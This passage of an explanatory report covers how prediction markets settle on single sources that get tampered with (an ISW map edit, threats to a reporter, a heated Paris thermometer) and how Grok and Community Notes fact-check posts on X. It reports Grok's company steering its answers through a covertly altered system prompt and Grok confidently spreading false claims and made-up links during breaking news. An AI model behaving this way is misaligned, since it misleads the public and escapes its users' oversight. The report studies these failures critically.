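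ISW's map did turn red at the intersection, Yes won, and the red patch then disappeared. 404 Media's *'Unauthorized' Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting* called the Russian advance fake. In its *Statement on ISW Mapping Methodology* (2025), published on 17 November, ISW confirmed that somebody had made an "unauthorized and unapproved edit" on the night of 15 November, and apologised. It said the edit was gone before the next day's work began. (404 Media puts the change earlier, before 10:48 UTC on 15 November.)

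The contract for that date drew $289,000 in trades. Responsible Statecraft's *Think tanker altered Ukraine war map before big Polymarket payout* puts the whole market on Myrnohrad at $1.3 million. It gives the largest possible profit as 33,000 percent, which implies that some traders bought Yes for about 0.3 cents.

ISW's statement establishes that the edit was improper, but it does not mention betting, and the link to the market is inferred from the timing. On 18 November ISW removed a researcher's name from its maps and website. One unnamed source told Responsible Statecraft that the researcher had been fired, but ISW did not confirm this.

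The contract excluded "temporary glitches or errors in the map," and an edit that lasted less than a day arguably qualifies. But the winners were paid before the red patch disappeared. A false reading can determine the payout if it lasts longer than Polymarket's two-hour window for disputes.

ISW now puts a note on its map while staff are editing it, and another when the day's changes are final. It told 404 Media that it "strenuously objects" to the use of its maps for betting. Its *Fair Use and Attribution Policy* (2026) prohibits using them for "markets and speculative markets." DeepState, whose map is the backup, has also complained, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian war tracking project DeepState accuses crypto prediction platform Polymarket* (2025). Meduza counted nearly 100 active bets on the war, worth almost $100 million.

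### A report of a missile strike

On 10 March 2026, Emanuel Fabian, the military correspondent of The Times of Israel, reported that an Iranian missile had hit open ground outside Beit Shemesh, near Jerusalem, and injured nobody. He later wrote that it had landed about 500 metres from the nearest homes. Polymarket users were arguing over whether this strike counted in a market called "Iran strikes Israel on...?"

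According to Fox News' *Journalist reveals he received death threats from gamblers*, strangers began asking Fabian to change his report to say that an interceptor fragment had fallen, not a whole missile, and about $14 million was at stake. The request suggests that an intercepted missile would not have counted as a strike.

The requests turned into threats. FlowingData's *Threats from prediction market gamblers* (2026) quotes one man who wrote that if Fabian made his group lose $900,000, they would spend at least that much "to finish you." The same man also offered Fabian money. The Washington Post reviewed a WhatsApp message that gave Fabian 90 minutes to "update the lie," according to its report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

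Fabian kept his report as it was, went to the police and published an account of the threats. The police opened an investigation, and the Israeli army later confirmed that nobody had intercepted the missile, according to Particle.news' *Prediction Market Bettors Threatened Israeli Reporter Over Iran Strike Story*. Polymarket condemned the threats. NDTV's *Israeli Journalist Gets Death Threats After Reporting Missile Strike* reports that the company said it had banned the accounts of everyone involved and would pass their details to the authorities.

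The threats are well documented, but the $900,000 figure comes only from the sender. It is also unclear whether changing the report would have changed the payout. The source stayed accurate in this case because one reporter refused to give in, and an exchange can hardly count on that every time.

### The thermometer at Charles de Gaulle airport

Polymarket also takes bets on the highest temperature in Paris each day. Its rules for 16 April 2026 relied on one weather station at Charles de Gaulle airport, whose readings the website Wunderground reported in whole degrees. Corrections made after the data became final did not count.

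The station recorded sudden evening temperature jumps on 6 and 15 April. On 15 April the temperature had started to fall, then rose from 16.9°C to 21.9°C in 12 minutes while humidity plunged, according to Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026). The markets for the two days attracted about $1.4 million in bets, each with more than double the usual volume.

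One trader staked $119 on 15 April and made a profit of $21,398, according to NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026). Those figures imply a price of about half a cent per contract, so other traders thought the day's high was already settled. The stake was 20 times the trader's typical bet, and the trader later deleted the account. Bets on the jumps won about $34,000 across both days, according to Engadget's *Someone allegedly used a hairdryer to rig Polymarket weather bets*, which found no sign that Polymarket had made anyone return winnings.

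Traders, amateur meteorologists and Ruben Hallali, who runs the weather firm HD Rain, were the first to notice the readings. Hallali was already watching the station closely because his firm certifies insurance policies that pay out when the weather meets set conditions. No other station in the area recorded the jump on 15 April. France's weather service, Météo-France, inspected the equipment and complained to the airport police about tampering. It told DL News that it based the complaint on sensor data and "physical findings" on one of its instruments.

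That is strong evidence of interference, but it does not identify who did it or how. The popular story that someone used a hairdryer began as speculation on internet forums. Travel Extra's *Meteo-France says hairdryer was used to alter temperature readings at Paris CDG* attributes the story to the weather service in its headline, but the statement it quotes does not mention a hairdryer. It also quotes a member of a weather association who blamed "aberrant readings" on work on the station's shelter, but does not make clear which day's readings he meant.

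The Paris prosecutor's cybercrime unit opened an investigation on 4 May. In July France's gambling regulator, the ANJ, still said only that sensors "may have been hacked." ANJ's *Promotion of illegal gambling services* (2026) cites the case among its reasons for ordering internet providers to block Polymarket's website, although the main reason was that the site advertised illegal gambling. Polymarket (2026) replied that it had blocked trading from France since 2024, that most visitors came only for information, and that "Prediction markets help source truth." It did not mention the thermometer but said it was talking with the cybercrime unit. *Polymarket attaque son blocage en France et relance le bras de fer* (24matins, 2026) reports that Polymarket announced in August that it had gone to court over the block.

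Pilots and air traffic controllers also use the station's readings for takeoffs and landings, and Hallali warned that a false reading could be dangerous.

### One source or several?

When a bet names a single source to settle it, everyone can check the same page, and the oracle has little to interpret. But anyone who wants to change the outcome also knows which source to target.

The Paris bet shows how strong the temptation can be. The trader stood to gain $21,398 or lose $119. Suppose that an attempt to alter a source succeeds with probability *p* and costs *C*, which includes the risk of punishment as well as any equipment or bribe. With one source, tampering is profitable on average if

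21,398*p* − 119(1 − *p*) > *C*

If a majority of three sources settles the bet, the bettor has to alter at least two. Attempting two costs 2*C* and works with probability *p*². Attempting all three costs 3*C* but still works if one attempt fails, so the probability rises to 3*p*² − 2*p*³. The table shows the highest cost per source at which tampering is still profitable, assuming that attempts succeed or fail independently and that an unaltered source is always correct.

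| Chance that each attempt works | One source decides | Majority of three, two attempts | Majority of three, three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | $19,200 | $8,700 | $6,900 |
| 50% | $10,600 | $2,600 | $3,500 |

At a 90 percent success rate, the majority rule would deter a bettor whose cost per source is between $8,700 and $19,200, but not one who can heat a thermometer almost for free and does not expect to be caught.

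Larger bets weaken the protection further. A bettor trying to avoid a $900,000 loss, the sum named in the threat to Fabian, could spend up to $150,000 on each of three sources even if each attempt had only a 50 percent chance of success. Limiting the size of bets would reduce the amount worth spending on each source.

The sources also have to be independent. Three websites that republish the reading from Charles de Gaulle all rely on one thermometer, so anyone who heats it changes all three. A rule that used the median reading from three stations would have filtered out the jump on 15 April.

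Sources can disagree even when nobody tampers with them. On 29 October 2025, shortly before a market on it settled, ISW's map showed Russian forces holding a railway in the city of Kupiansk. The competing maps from DeepState and Liveuamap showed no such advance. Some traders suspected tampering, but Responsible Statecraft notes that front lines are especially hard to locate during fighting. Following the majority of the three maps would have overruled ISW even if ISW was right.

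How often sources disagree depends on how reliable they are. If three independent sources are each right 95 percent of the time on a yes-or-no question, they will disagree in about 14 percent of cases. A rule that requires all three to agree leaves those cases unsettled, while a majority vote settles every case and is right 99.3 percent of the time overall.

Requiring sources to agree also has the weakness of the rule in the market on Zelenskyy's suit, which favoured No when sources disagreed. Someone who has bet on No needs to change only one source's report, so a single reporter can be worth threatening even if a dozen others have covered the same event.

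### What the exchanges changed

Polymarket has since changed the rules of at least some war markets. In *Will Russia enter Myrne by...?*, a change to the map counts only if it lasts through ISW's next full daily update. Under that rule, the Myrnohrad edit would not have counted, because it disappeared before the next day's work began. The delay is a minor burden on traders and gives ISW's staff time to find a mistake. But the contract still relies on ISW's map, a use that ISW's policy prohibits.

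The change in Paris was weaker. On 19 April Polymarket switched to a station at another airport, Le Bourget, but bets still depend on one thermometer. A contract from late May, reproduced in Accrue's *Will the highest temperature in Paris be 34°C on May 28?*, cannot resolve until the station's first reading for the following day appears. This prevents a payout before the day is over, but a false peak would still be in the record the next morning.

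A daily maximum is unusually easy to falsify because one brief spike can determine it. Heating the sensor by five degrees for half an hour would raise a 24-hour average by only about 0.1 degrees.

The same idea lies behind Polymarket's use of average prices to settle cryptocurrency bets. Traders can move the price that settles such a bet by buying or selling the currency itself. CryptoNexa's *Stanford study pins Polymarket bitcoin settlement manipulation on contract design* (2026) reports that suspicious trading largely disappeared when contracts ran for 15 minutes instead of five. The researchers also proposed settling on an average price over time. Polymarket made that change for seven cryptocurrencies in August 2026, according to Carter's *Polymarket ajuste la résolution des marchés de crypto-monnaies pour contrer la manipulation* (2026).

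Kalshi has instead made a source its business partner. In August it announced that The Weather Company, which runs The Weather Channel's app, would supply data to verify some of its weather markets. Gil (2026), in *Kalshi Teams Up With the Weather Co*, reports that trading in Kalshi's climate and weather category was on course for $1.1 billion a year. Unlike ISW, The Weather Company has agreed to the role and can prepare for attempts at tampering. It will also show Kalshi's odds in its app and on its website, so it will be promoting bets that it helps settle.

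## Grok as a fact-checker on X

Many people who doubt a post on X reply to it with "@grok is this true?" Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, then answers publicly. Unlike traders on a prediction market, who can look up which source will settle their bet, these users have no rule that says which source decides the question. Grok's answer has no legal force and triggers no payment, but most of the posts people ask about get no other public check on X.

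### From question to answer

X has offered Grok inside its conversation threads since March 2025. A user tags the chatbot in a reply to a post, usually without saying which part seems doubtful. The software passes the post to a large language model, often with its images and the surrounding conversation, and the model may search X and the web for related material. The model then writes a short answer, which X publishes under the user's question without an editor reading it first.

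In the spring of 2025, people waited a median of 2.68 minutes for a reply from Grok (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, *Asking Grok*, 2026). By early 2026, the median wait was 59 seconds (Wack and Warren, *Fact-check?*, 2026). X now reserves Grok's replies for paying subscribers at busy times.

Two people who ask Grok about the same post can get opposite answers. A language model usually picks each word partly at random from the likely ones, so its answers vary even if nothing else changes. The search results Grok uses may also differ from one minute to the next.

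### Why the verdict can change

When an event is new, Grok depends heavily on whatever its search finds, which exposes it to common-source errors. In June 2025, during the war between Israel and Iran, a false claim spread that flight-tracking data showed Chinese cargo planes carrying military aid to Iran. Six days after the claim first appeared, NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, put it to 11 chatbots, and six of them repeated it as fact. On X, the public accounts of Grok and a rival bot, Perplexity, both confirmed it, with Perplexity citing "multiple credible reports." Checking one bot's answer against the other's would not have revealed the error.

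Accurate reports can also lead to a wrong verdict. In the same war, users asked Grok about an AI-generated video of buildings collapsing in Tel Aviv. *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025), by the disinformation research group DFRLab, describes how Grok cited news from CBS, Newsweek and CNN and concluded that the footage seemed real. Those reports supported the claim that missiles had hit Israel, but they were not evidence that this video showed a real strike.

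xAI can change the answers through the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives along with every question. On 14 May 2025 Grok began bringing up violence against white South Africans in replies to unrelated posts, and xAI said somebody had altered the prompt without permission. Two months later the programmer Simon Willison discovered that Grok sometimes looked up Musk's own posts before answering a controversial question, as Techdirt's *Twitter Is Dead, X Is Elon’s Personal Propaganda Platform* (2025) reports. More recently, researchers who studied Grok's election advice found extra instructions, invisible to the user, in some requests, according to Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026).

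These episodes show that the company can steer the verdicts, but Grok does not simply repeat Musk's opinions. PsyPost describes a comparison in which Grok affirmed that humans are changing the climate, called creationism false and said Donald Trump had made tens of thousands of false or misleading statements. Rival models gave very similar answers. Grok also continues to rely on sources that Musk has disparaged, such as Wikipedia and Reuters, as Mantzarlis (2026) notes in *Who gets Grokked the most?*

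Changing the model can matter as much as changing the instructions. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) asked six versions of Grok to score the credibility of one pseudo-scientific, ethnonationalist statement. Each version answered 20 times in November 2025, with deliberate randomness set to zero.

| Version of Grok | Average credibility score | Lowest and highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 74.8 | 70–75 |
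| Grok 4 Fast | 70.0 | 70–70 |
| Grok 4 Fast Reasoning | 54.0 | 30–75 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | 50.5 | 25–70 |
| Grok 3 | 30.0 | 30–30 |
| Grok 4 | 24.2 | 15–40 |

The two older, slower versions of Grok gave scores in line with those of other companies' models, which rated the statement between 15 and 35. The "Fast" versions were the outliers, and those that reasoned before answering varied by 45 points from one attempt to the next. This shows that a company could unintentionally reverse a verdict by switching to a faster model, though one statement is not enough to compare the versions in general.

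### Who asks, and about whom

The largest study of these requests, by Thomas Renault, Mohsen Mosleh and David Rand, has several drafts with different totals. Its September 2026 draft, which has two more authors, counts 1,555,275 English-language requests to Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025, as Wack and Warren report. An earlier draft, *@Grok Is This True?*, counted 1,671,841, or 7.6 percent of everything people asked the two bots. Most of the requests were about politics, economics and current events.

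The people asking Grok were more often Republicans, while those asking Perplexity were more often Democrats. In posts about the first draft, Rand put the difference at 59 percent for Grok and 16 percent for Perplexity. Users of both parties were more likely to question posts by Republicans, and both bots rated those posts inaccurate more often than posts by Democrats. A bot built only to please its owner's political side would be unlikely to produce that result. However, users chose which posts to question, so the ratings do not measure the accuracy of everything each party posts.

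Most of Grok's answers on X get few views. Bobek and her co-authors collected 169,137 exchanges with Grok from 7 March to 28 May 2025, of which 17.8 percent were requests to verify something. The median reply had 44 views and no likes, reposts or replies. If each answer got 44 views, 300 answers under a viral post would get about 13,000, while the post may have millions. However, the median understates the reach of the few answers that spread, and X does not count views of a screenshot as views of the answer.

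Bobek and her co-authors also report that 76.8 percent of the users in their data asked Grok only once, and conclude that use is "widespread but shallow." The sample is weak evidence for that conclusion. DFRLab counted about 450,000 Grok posts in four days of June 2025, so the sample's 169,137 exchanges over nearly three months were probably a small fraction of the total. Someone who asked Grok ten times that spring would usually have appeared in the sample once or not at all.

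### Agreement with professional fact-checkers

Renault and his co-authors hired professional fact-checkers to rate some of the same posts as the bots. Both the sample and the results changed between drafts:

| | Earlier draft | September 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Posts rated by fact-checkers | 100 | 188 |
| Grok's agreement with fact-checkers | 54.5% | 57.9% |
| Fact-checkers' agreement with one another | 64.0% | 59.3% |
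| Difference | 9.5 points | 1.4 points |

In the later draft, which uses a larger sample and names the model as Grok-3, the bot agreed with a fact-checker almost as often as another fact-checker did. The remaining difference could easily be due to chance. The gap narrowed partly because Grok's agreement with the fact-checkers rose by 3.4 points, but more because the fact-checkers' agreement with one another fell by 4.7 points.

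An agreement rate of 57.9 percent does not mean that Grok was wrong 42 percent of the time, because the fact-checker may have been the one who erred. A simplified calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose every verdict is either true or false, everyone's errors are independent, each fact-checker is right with probability *a*, and Grok is right with probability *g*. Two fact-checkers agree if both are right or both are wrong:

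*a*² + (1 − *a*)² = 0.593, and so *a* is about 0.72

Grok and a fact-checker agree under the same conditions:

*ga* + (1 − *g*)(1 − *a*) = 0.579, and so *g* is about 0.68

On these assumptions, Grok would be right about 68 percent of the time and a fact-checker about 72 percent. The true figures could be quite different, because the real ratings had intermediate grades, so some disagreements were only over degree, and because fact-checkers who consult the same articles can make the same mistake. But the calculation does show that any bot's score is hard to interpret when agreement among the human judges is low.

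According to the earlier draft, Grok did better outside X. When the researchers queried Grok 4 through its API, its verdicts matched the fact-checkers' 64 percent of the time, which is as often as the fact-checkers agreed with one another. Some of the public bot's errors therefore came from its older model or the way X ran it, rather than from a limit of the technology.

The two bots agreed on 52.6 percent of the posts that both rated. On 13.6 percent, one rated the post true and the other false. On the rest, about a third, they differed less sharply, for example because one gave a mixed verdict.

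### Verdicts from January and February 2026

To estimate how often the posts that people doubt are accurate, Wack and Warren took a 10 percent random sample of replies that asked Grok to check a post using one of four English phrases, such as "is this true." The sample contained 47,899 queries from two months, which implies about 8,000 such questions a day. After dropping deleted posts and questions about replies, they had 29,294 posts. They used the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 to classify Grok's answers. It often disagreed with human coders about which answers were mixed, but when both assigned a true or false verdict, they matched at least 96 percent of the time.

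Of the posts Grok answered questions about, it called 40.0 percent true and 37.9 percent false, gave a mixed answer on 20.0 percent and declined to judge the rest. It gave a true-or-false verdict on 19,042 posts and called 51.4 percent of those true.

Grok called about half of the posts true, but random guessing would produce a similar share, so the figure doesn't show whether its verdicts were correct. To check them, the researchers gave 600 of the cases to a Perplexity model with web search. Where that model reached a conclusion, its findings matched 84 percent of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80 percent of the "false" ones.

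That result is compatible with the earlier study, even though the bots agreed only 52.6 percent of the time there. Another 13.6 percent of their answers were directly opposed, so the agreement rate is about 79 percent if partial disagreements are excluded. Either way, Grok was not guessing, but the agreement is weaker evidence that it was right, since the two bots had also agreed about the Chinese cargo planes.

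Readers often had little to check an answer against. Only 30.4 percent of the answers named a source or gave a link, while 59.8 percent referred vaguely to reports or searches and 9.8 percent offered no evidence. The links Grok gives can also be unreliable. In a 2025 Columbia Journalism Review test, Grok-3 found the correct news article for 21 percent of 200 quotations and often supplied links that were broken or made up.

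Grok covered far more posts than Community Notes, X's system in which volunteers write corrections and rate one another's. Only 3.3 percent of the posts that users asked Grok about had a note on display, and 84.4 percent had no note, not even an unpublished one. Of the 968 posts with a displayed note, only 55 had it before the first question to Grok, and the median note appeared 7.3 hours after that question.

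Displayed notes tended to match Grok's verdicts, appearing on 7.0 percent of the posts it called false and 1.6 percent of those it called true. Across the 19,042 verdicts, these rates imply about 650 and 160 posts, so Grok had called true roughly one in five of the posts that a note flagged as misleading. In over a third of those cases, the note objected to missing context or a minor detail rather than the main claim, so notes directly contradicted Grok on about one in eight of the flagged posts. Most of these notes did not yet exist when people first asked Grok, so it could not have consulted them.

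The even split between true and false also affects how to test a fact-checking program. Wack and Warren calculated that only 8 percent of the claims in an archive of professional fact-checks were rated true, because fact-checkers mainly look for falsehoods. A program that called everything false would score 92 percent on that archive. It would score about 49 percent on the posts that people question on X, if Grok's own verdicts are roughly right. A good score on known falsehoods is therefore poor evidence that a program rarely rejects true claims.

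### Wrong answers during breaking news

The clearest record of Grok changing its answer comes from the first days of the Israel-Iran war in June 2025. After Iran fired missiles at Israel, an AI-generated video of a ruined airport, supposedly Ben Gurion near Tel Aviv, reached 6.8 million views. The man who posted it insisted it was real and invited people to ask Grok. Grok replied to him that it was probably fabricated. Other users kept asking Grok about the video, and DFRLab found 312 of its answers.

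Grok gave conflicting answers about the airport video, sometimes within the same minute. In some, it said the airport had not been destroyed. In others, it attributed the damage to a Houthi missile that had struck the airport area in May, or placed the scene in Beirut, Gaza or Tehran. It said the video contained the words "Gaza" or "Beirut Airport", though the only text was "Tel Aviv" in Arabic. Before a Community Note appeared, 31 percent of the answers wrongly confirmed damage at Tel Aviv's airport. The share of wrong answers rises to 34 percent with those that confirmed the damage but named another airport.

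The earliest screenshot of the note dates from 2:39 p.m. Eastern time. Grok began citing it at 2:40 and did so 67 times when telling users that the video was fake. Grok's accuracy improved, although a few later answers still called the footage real. The correction came from the volunteers who wrote and rated the note, and Grok quickly passed it on.

Grok also rejected genuine material that month. During protests in Los Angeles, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, posted photographs of National Guard troops sleeping on bare floors. Grok told some users that the pictures dated from the 2021 withdrawal from Afghanistan, and one of them posted a screenshot of its answer to accuse Newsom of sharing fakes. The fact-checking organisation PolitiFact found that Grok was wrong, and Grok later corrected itself, according to Al Jazeera's *As millions adopt Grok to fact-check, misinformation abounds*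 (2025). By then, the screenshot could circulate without the correction.

On 14 December 2025, two gunmen attacked a Hanukkah celebration at Bondi Beach in Sydney. Video showed a bystander, Ahmed al-Ahmed, taking a gun from one of them. Grok told one user that the footage was an old clip of a man climbing a palm tree in a car park. In another answer, it credited "Edward Crabtree," a fictitious IT worker from an article on a fake news site, with disarming the gunman. Grok later identified al-Ahmed correctly and attributed the false name to viral posts.

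The three cases have different causes. In the airport case, Grok misread an image and gave inconsistent answers, so anyone who scrolled through the replies could see that something was wrong. With about a third of answers wrong and errors independent of each other, someone who asked three times would have had a two-in-three chance of getting contradictory answers. Asking again would not have helped with "Edward Crabtree," because each search could turn up the same fake article.

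Mantzarlis, who edits Indicator, a publication on digital deception, says Grok confidently spread misinformation about several events, including Bondi Beach, the killing of Alex Pretti by federal agents in Minneapolis in January 2026, and the American strikes on Iran. He reports that X's head of product has publicly corrected Grok. He strongly advises against asking Grok about a single fast-moving story, but accepts that its verdicts may be right more often than wrong over large numbers of posts.

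### Tests of newer models

In February 2026, the British charity Full Fact began testing Grok 4, ChatGPT 5 and several of Google's Gemini models. Just before publishing a fact-check, its reporters asked the models a neutral question about the claim. The article was not yet online, so no model could copy its conclusion. The results, published in August, included multiple errors, some of them by Grok. Various models wrongly located footage in Iran or Israel, misidentified AI-generated political banners as real and called a fake council poster official. These examples show that such errors persist, but they do not give an error rate.

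*Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026), by ASL19, which publishes the Persian-language fact-checking site Factnameh, describes Grok's replies during the Iran war of February to April 2026. Grok missed some manipulated images and correctly identified others, citing professional fact-checks. As with the airport video, some of its accuracy depended on checks that people had already done.

*NewsBench* (October 2026) compared four models, in the versions available on 10 May, on questions about the news. Grok 4.3 came last, with 57.1 percent of its responses passing the factual accuracy test. Another AI model graded the responses and tended to reject claims that human experts accepted. However, a second review of more than 200 such cases found that 60 percent of the rejections were either correct or raised a real ambiguity. For example, the grader had rejected a claim that all restrictions on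 Iran's missile programme had expired, when some remained.

The experts themselves agreed only moderately about which claims held up, scoring 0.39 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. One disputed claim was that "most states" openly see a serious problem with the legitimacy of the UN Security Council. People can read the same evidence and disagree about whether it covers most states.

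Stronger models have not removed such disagreements. *Beyond Benchmarks*, a 2026 study by the fact-checking company Lenz, tested five leading models on 1,000 claims submitted by Lenz's users. On 63 percent of the claims, at least two models gave different verdicts. Some of these disagreements were only between neighbouring grades on a five-point scale from true to false. But a user who sees only one model's verdict does not learn that another model would have worded it differently or rejected the claim.

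Better evidence may improve chatbots' fact-checking more than a better model would. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* summarises a test of 15 models, not including Grok, on 6,000 claims that PolitiFact had already checked. The most promising way to improve the models was to give them a curated set of evidence, but no such set exists in the first hours of an attack or a war.

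### Do people believe the answers?

*Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2024) reports the first large experiment on AI fact-checks. Participants saw political headlines, some with a verdict from an early version of ChatGPT. The model correctly identified most of the false headlines, but its verdicts did not make people significantly better at telling true headlines from false ones, while fact-checks written by humans did. People believed true headlines less when the model wrongly labelled them false, and believed false headlines more when the model was unsure about them.

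The model was weak by current standards, so its error rate is out of date. How readers responded to its errors matters more, and later work has found a similar response. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026) reports that chatbots lowered people's trust in false headlines, but also changed their trust significantly when the chatbots' answers were wrong or inconclusive. People evidently could not identify and ignore the bad answers.

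*Perceiving AI intervention does not compromise the persuasive effect of fact-checking* (Chae and Tewksbury, 2024) describes three experiments with 3,978 people. In them, fact-checks still helped participants tell true from false when they knew AI was involved.

Renault and his co-authors tested Grok and Perplexity, the two bots people use for fact-checking on X, in a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans. Reading a bot's fact-check made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks had in earlier studies. Republicans and Democrats responded differently when told that the fact-check came from Grok, but not when told that it came from Perplexity.

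The 2026 headline study found, by contrast, that a chatbot's perceived politics did not affect how well it reduced trust in falsehoods. Grok may be a special case, because so many people associate it with Musk. If so, a correct answer from Grok will be least persuasive to people who distrust him, and the same answer under another name might persuade them more.

A short calculation reconciles most of these results. If a verdict moves belief by an amount *d* in whichever direction it points, and is right with probability *g*, the average movement towards the truth is

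*gd* − (1 − *g*)*d* = (2*g* − 1)*d*

People gain 0.8*d* on average when fact-checks are 90 percent accurate, but only 0.36*d* at 68 percent, the rough estimate for Grok. Unsure or mixed answers can reduce the gain further. Even if readers react to every verdict in the same way, an experiment can therefore show a large benefit when most of its fact-checks are correct, and little or none when many are wrong.

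### One system answering everyone

The average gain is useful because most people who question a post on X would otherwise see no correction or confirmation. Grok responds in about a minute, but people are slow to ask, which reduces the advantage of its speed. In the sample from spring 2025, they asked for verification a median of six hours after the post appeared. The first displayed note still typically came about 15 hours after the request.

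The average error rate doesn't show how the errors are distributed. Suppose 300 people ask about the same false video and each answer has a 31 percent chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, about 93 people get a wrong answer and 207 get a right one, so many people in the thread can object. If all the answers depend on one search result that has a 31 percent chance of being misleading, there is a 31 percent chance that all 300 are wrong. The expected number of misled people is the same in both cases, but in the second there may be nobody in the thread with a reason to doubt the answer. The airport video was closer to the first case, and the cargo-plane rumour to the second.

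A fault in Grok can also affect answers to unrelated questions. In August 2026, a technical glitch gave users nonsensical replies, according to The American Bazaar's *Grok users report nonsensical responses from the chatbot* (2026). Those errors were probably easy to recognize, but a subtle change to the system prompt or a switch to another model could affect just as many answers and be harder to notice.

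Grok may also weaken Community Notes, a source that corrects it. Indicator describes a working paper by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou, who used three months of data from before Grok's launch to project how Community Notes would have developed without it. In the three months after the launch, requests for notes, the number of contributors, notes written and ratings all fell below that projection. Community Notes was already declining slowly, though, and three months of data is a weak basis for a projection. Bobek and her co-authors also found that posts which drew more questions to Grok were no more or less likely to get a displayed note. But if people do ask Grok instead of writing and rating notes, it will have fewer notes to cite the next time a fake video spreads.

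## Community Notes: a verdict only when opponents agree

X publishes Grok's answers without anyone approving them first. But it shows a Community Note, a correction written by volunteers, under a post only if contributors who usually disagree with one another find it helpful. The system began in January 2021 as a small American pilot called Birdwatch, and Meta, TikTok and YouTube have since introduced or tested versions of it. X publishes the ranking program and its data, so outsiders can check how it selects notes.

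### From draft to displayed note

A contributor writes a short explanation, usually with a link to a source, and classifies the post as potentially misleading or not misleading. Other contributors rate the note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, and pick reasons from a list. In *COMMUNITYNOTES*, Xing, Nakov and colleagues (2025) collected notes on 104,966 posts and found that one of the most common reasons for rejecting a note was that the post did not need one. A low rating therefore does not always mean that raters thought the note was wrong.

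Most notes never get a verdict and keep the label "Needs More Ratings." X displays only notes that call a post misleading, so the system cannot confirm that a doubted post is accurate, as Wack and Warren point out.

### The ranking formula

The main model turns each rating into a number: 1 for helpful, 0.5 for somewhat helpful and 0 for not helpful. It then predicts how each person will rate each note:

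predicted rating = μ + user intercept + note intercept + (user factor × note factor)

- μ is the general tendency of all raters to call notes helpful.
- The user intercept measures how generous this rater is compared with others.
- The user factor and the note factor place the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints. If both are on the same side, their product is positive and raises the predicted rating. If they are on opposite sides, it lowers the prediction.
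- The note intercept is the helpfulness that remains after the other terms have accounted for generosity and viewpoint.

Nobody tells the program which raters are on the left or the right. If two groups keep rating the same notes in opposite ways, the predictions improve when the program gives their members factors with opposite signs.

The program looks for the values that minimize the sum of its squared errors and a penalty for large values. Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026) explain in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* that the penalty is five times as heavy on the intercepts as on the factors. The program therefore attributes support to a shared viewpoint where it can, and only the rest to the note itself.

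*Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) reports that a note needs an intercept of at least 0.40 and a factor between −0.5 and 0.5 to be shown. Helpful ratings must also outnumber unhelpful ones by a minimum margin, and another filter holds back notes whose early ratings are sharply polarised. X waits a further 30 to 60 minutes before showing a qualifying note, and the note's status can change for two weeks after it is created. Since November 2025, X has also run a second model that can publish notes with fewer ratings, so a note can now appear without meeting the 0.40 threshold.

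### Two notes with the same average

In a simplified example, 100 people, 80 from camp A and 20 from camp B, each rate the same two notes. All are equally generous, so their user intercepts are 0. The value of μ is 0.2, and the user factor is 0.8 in camp A and −0.8 in camp B.

| | Note with one camp's support | Note with both camps' support |
|---|---|---|
| "Helpful" ratings in camp A | 80 of 80 | 64 of 80 |
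| "Helpful" ratings in camp B | 0 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Average rating | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Note intercept | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Note factor | 0.625 | 0 |
| Displayed | No | Yes |

For the first note, the model has to predict 1 in camp A and 0 in camp B. Writing *i* for the note intercept and *f* for the note factor gives two equations:

0.2 + *i* + 0.8*f* = 1

0.2 + *i* − 0.8*f* = 0

Adding them gives *i* = 0.3, and subtracting them gives *f* = 0.625, so the note fails both tests. For the second note, the model has to predict 0.8 in both camps, so *f* is 0 and *i* is 0.6. These figures leave out the penalties, which would lower the intercepts to about 0.27 and 0.53 without changing the result.

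A simple vote would have displayed both notes. The formula weighs the two camps equally regardless of how many raters each has, so a thousand more supporters from camp A would leave the first note's intercept at 0.3. But the camps do not have to agree completely. In this example, a note that everyone in camp A found helpful would pass if slightly more than a fifth of camp B did too.

### Why good notes wait for ratings

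The penalty on the note intercept stops a few friends from pushing a note through. It has the same effect as giving every note about nine imaginary ratings that show no support. To pass, a note with *k* real ratings needs average support, after subtracting the other terms, of at least 0.40 × (1 + 9/*k*). That is 0.76 for a note with 10 ratings and 0.44 for a note with 100.

Community Notes also holds back many notes that people like. Laprevotte examined 529,847 notes that lacked only a high enough intercept, the algorithm's helpfulness score. About a third had strong enough average support and just needed more ratings of the same kind. Many will never get them, since 44 percent of the older notes in this group received no further ratings from established raters after the first day.

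A favourable rating can lower a note's score. If the model predicts a rating of 0.8 from a generous, like-minded rater, a "helpful" rating adds only 0.2 of unexplained support. That reduces the average, and a note just above the threshold can fall below it.

### How accurate are the notes?

In a study by Matthew Allen and colleagues (2024), medical professionals judged 98 percent of the notes they assessed about COVID-19 vaccines to be accurate. Mohammed Saeed and colleagues (2022) found that notes from the Birdwatch pilot agreed with professional fact-checkers far more often than they disagreed. Both results, which Laprevotte cites, are encouraging, but the vaccine figure covers one subject with a large body of published evidence, and both studies predate AI note writers.

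Experiments have also shown that the combined ratings of small, politically balanced crowds can come close to professional accuracy. But researchers can choose a balanced crowd and decide what it rates, while people on X rate what they happen to see and care about.

Measuring the accuracy of notes also leaves out the false posts that never get one. Soham De and colleagues (2024) found that 91 percent of posts with at least one proposed note never displayed one. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism and disinformation, sampled widely shared false claims about two American hurricanes in 2024 and found that only 10 percent received a visible note, after an average of 46 hours.

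Estimates of the usual delay vary, partly because researchers start the clock at different points:

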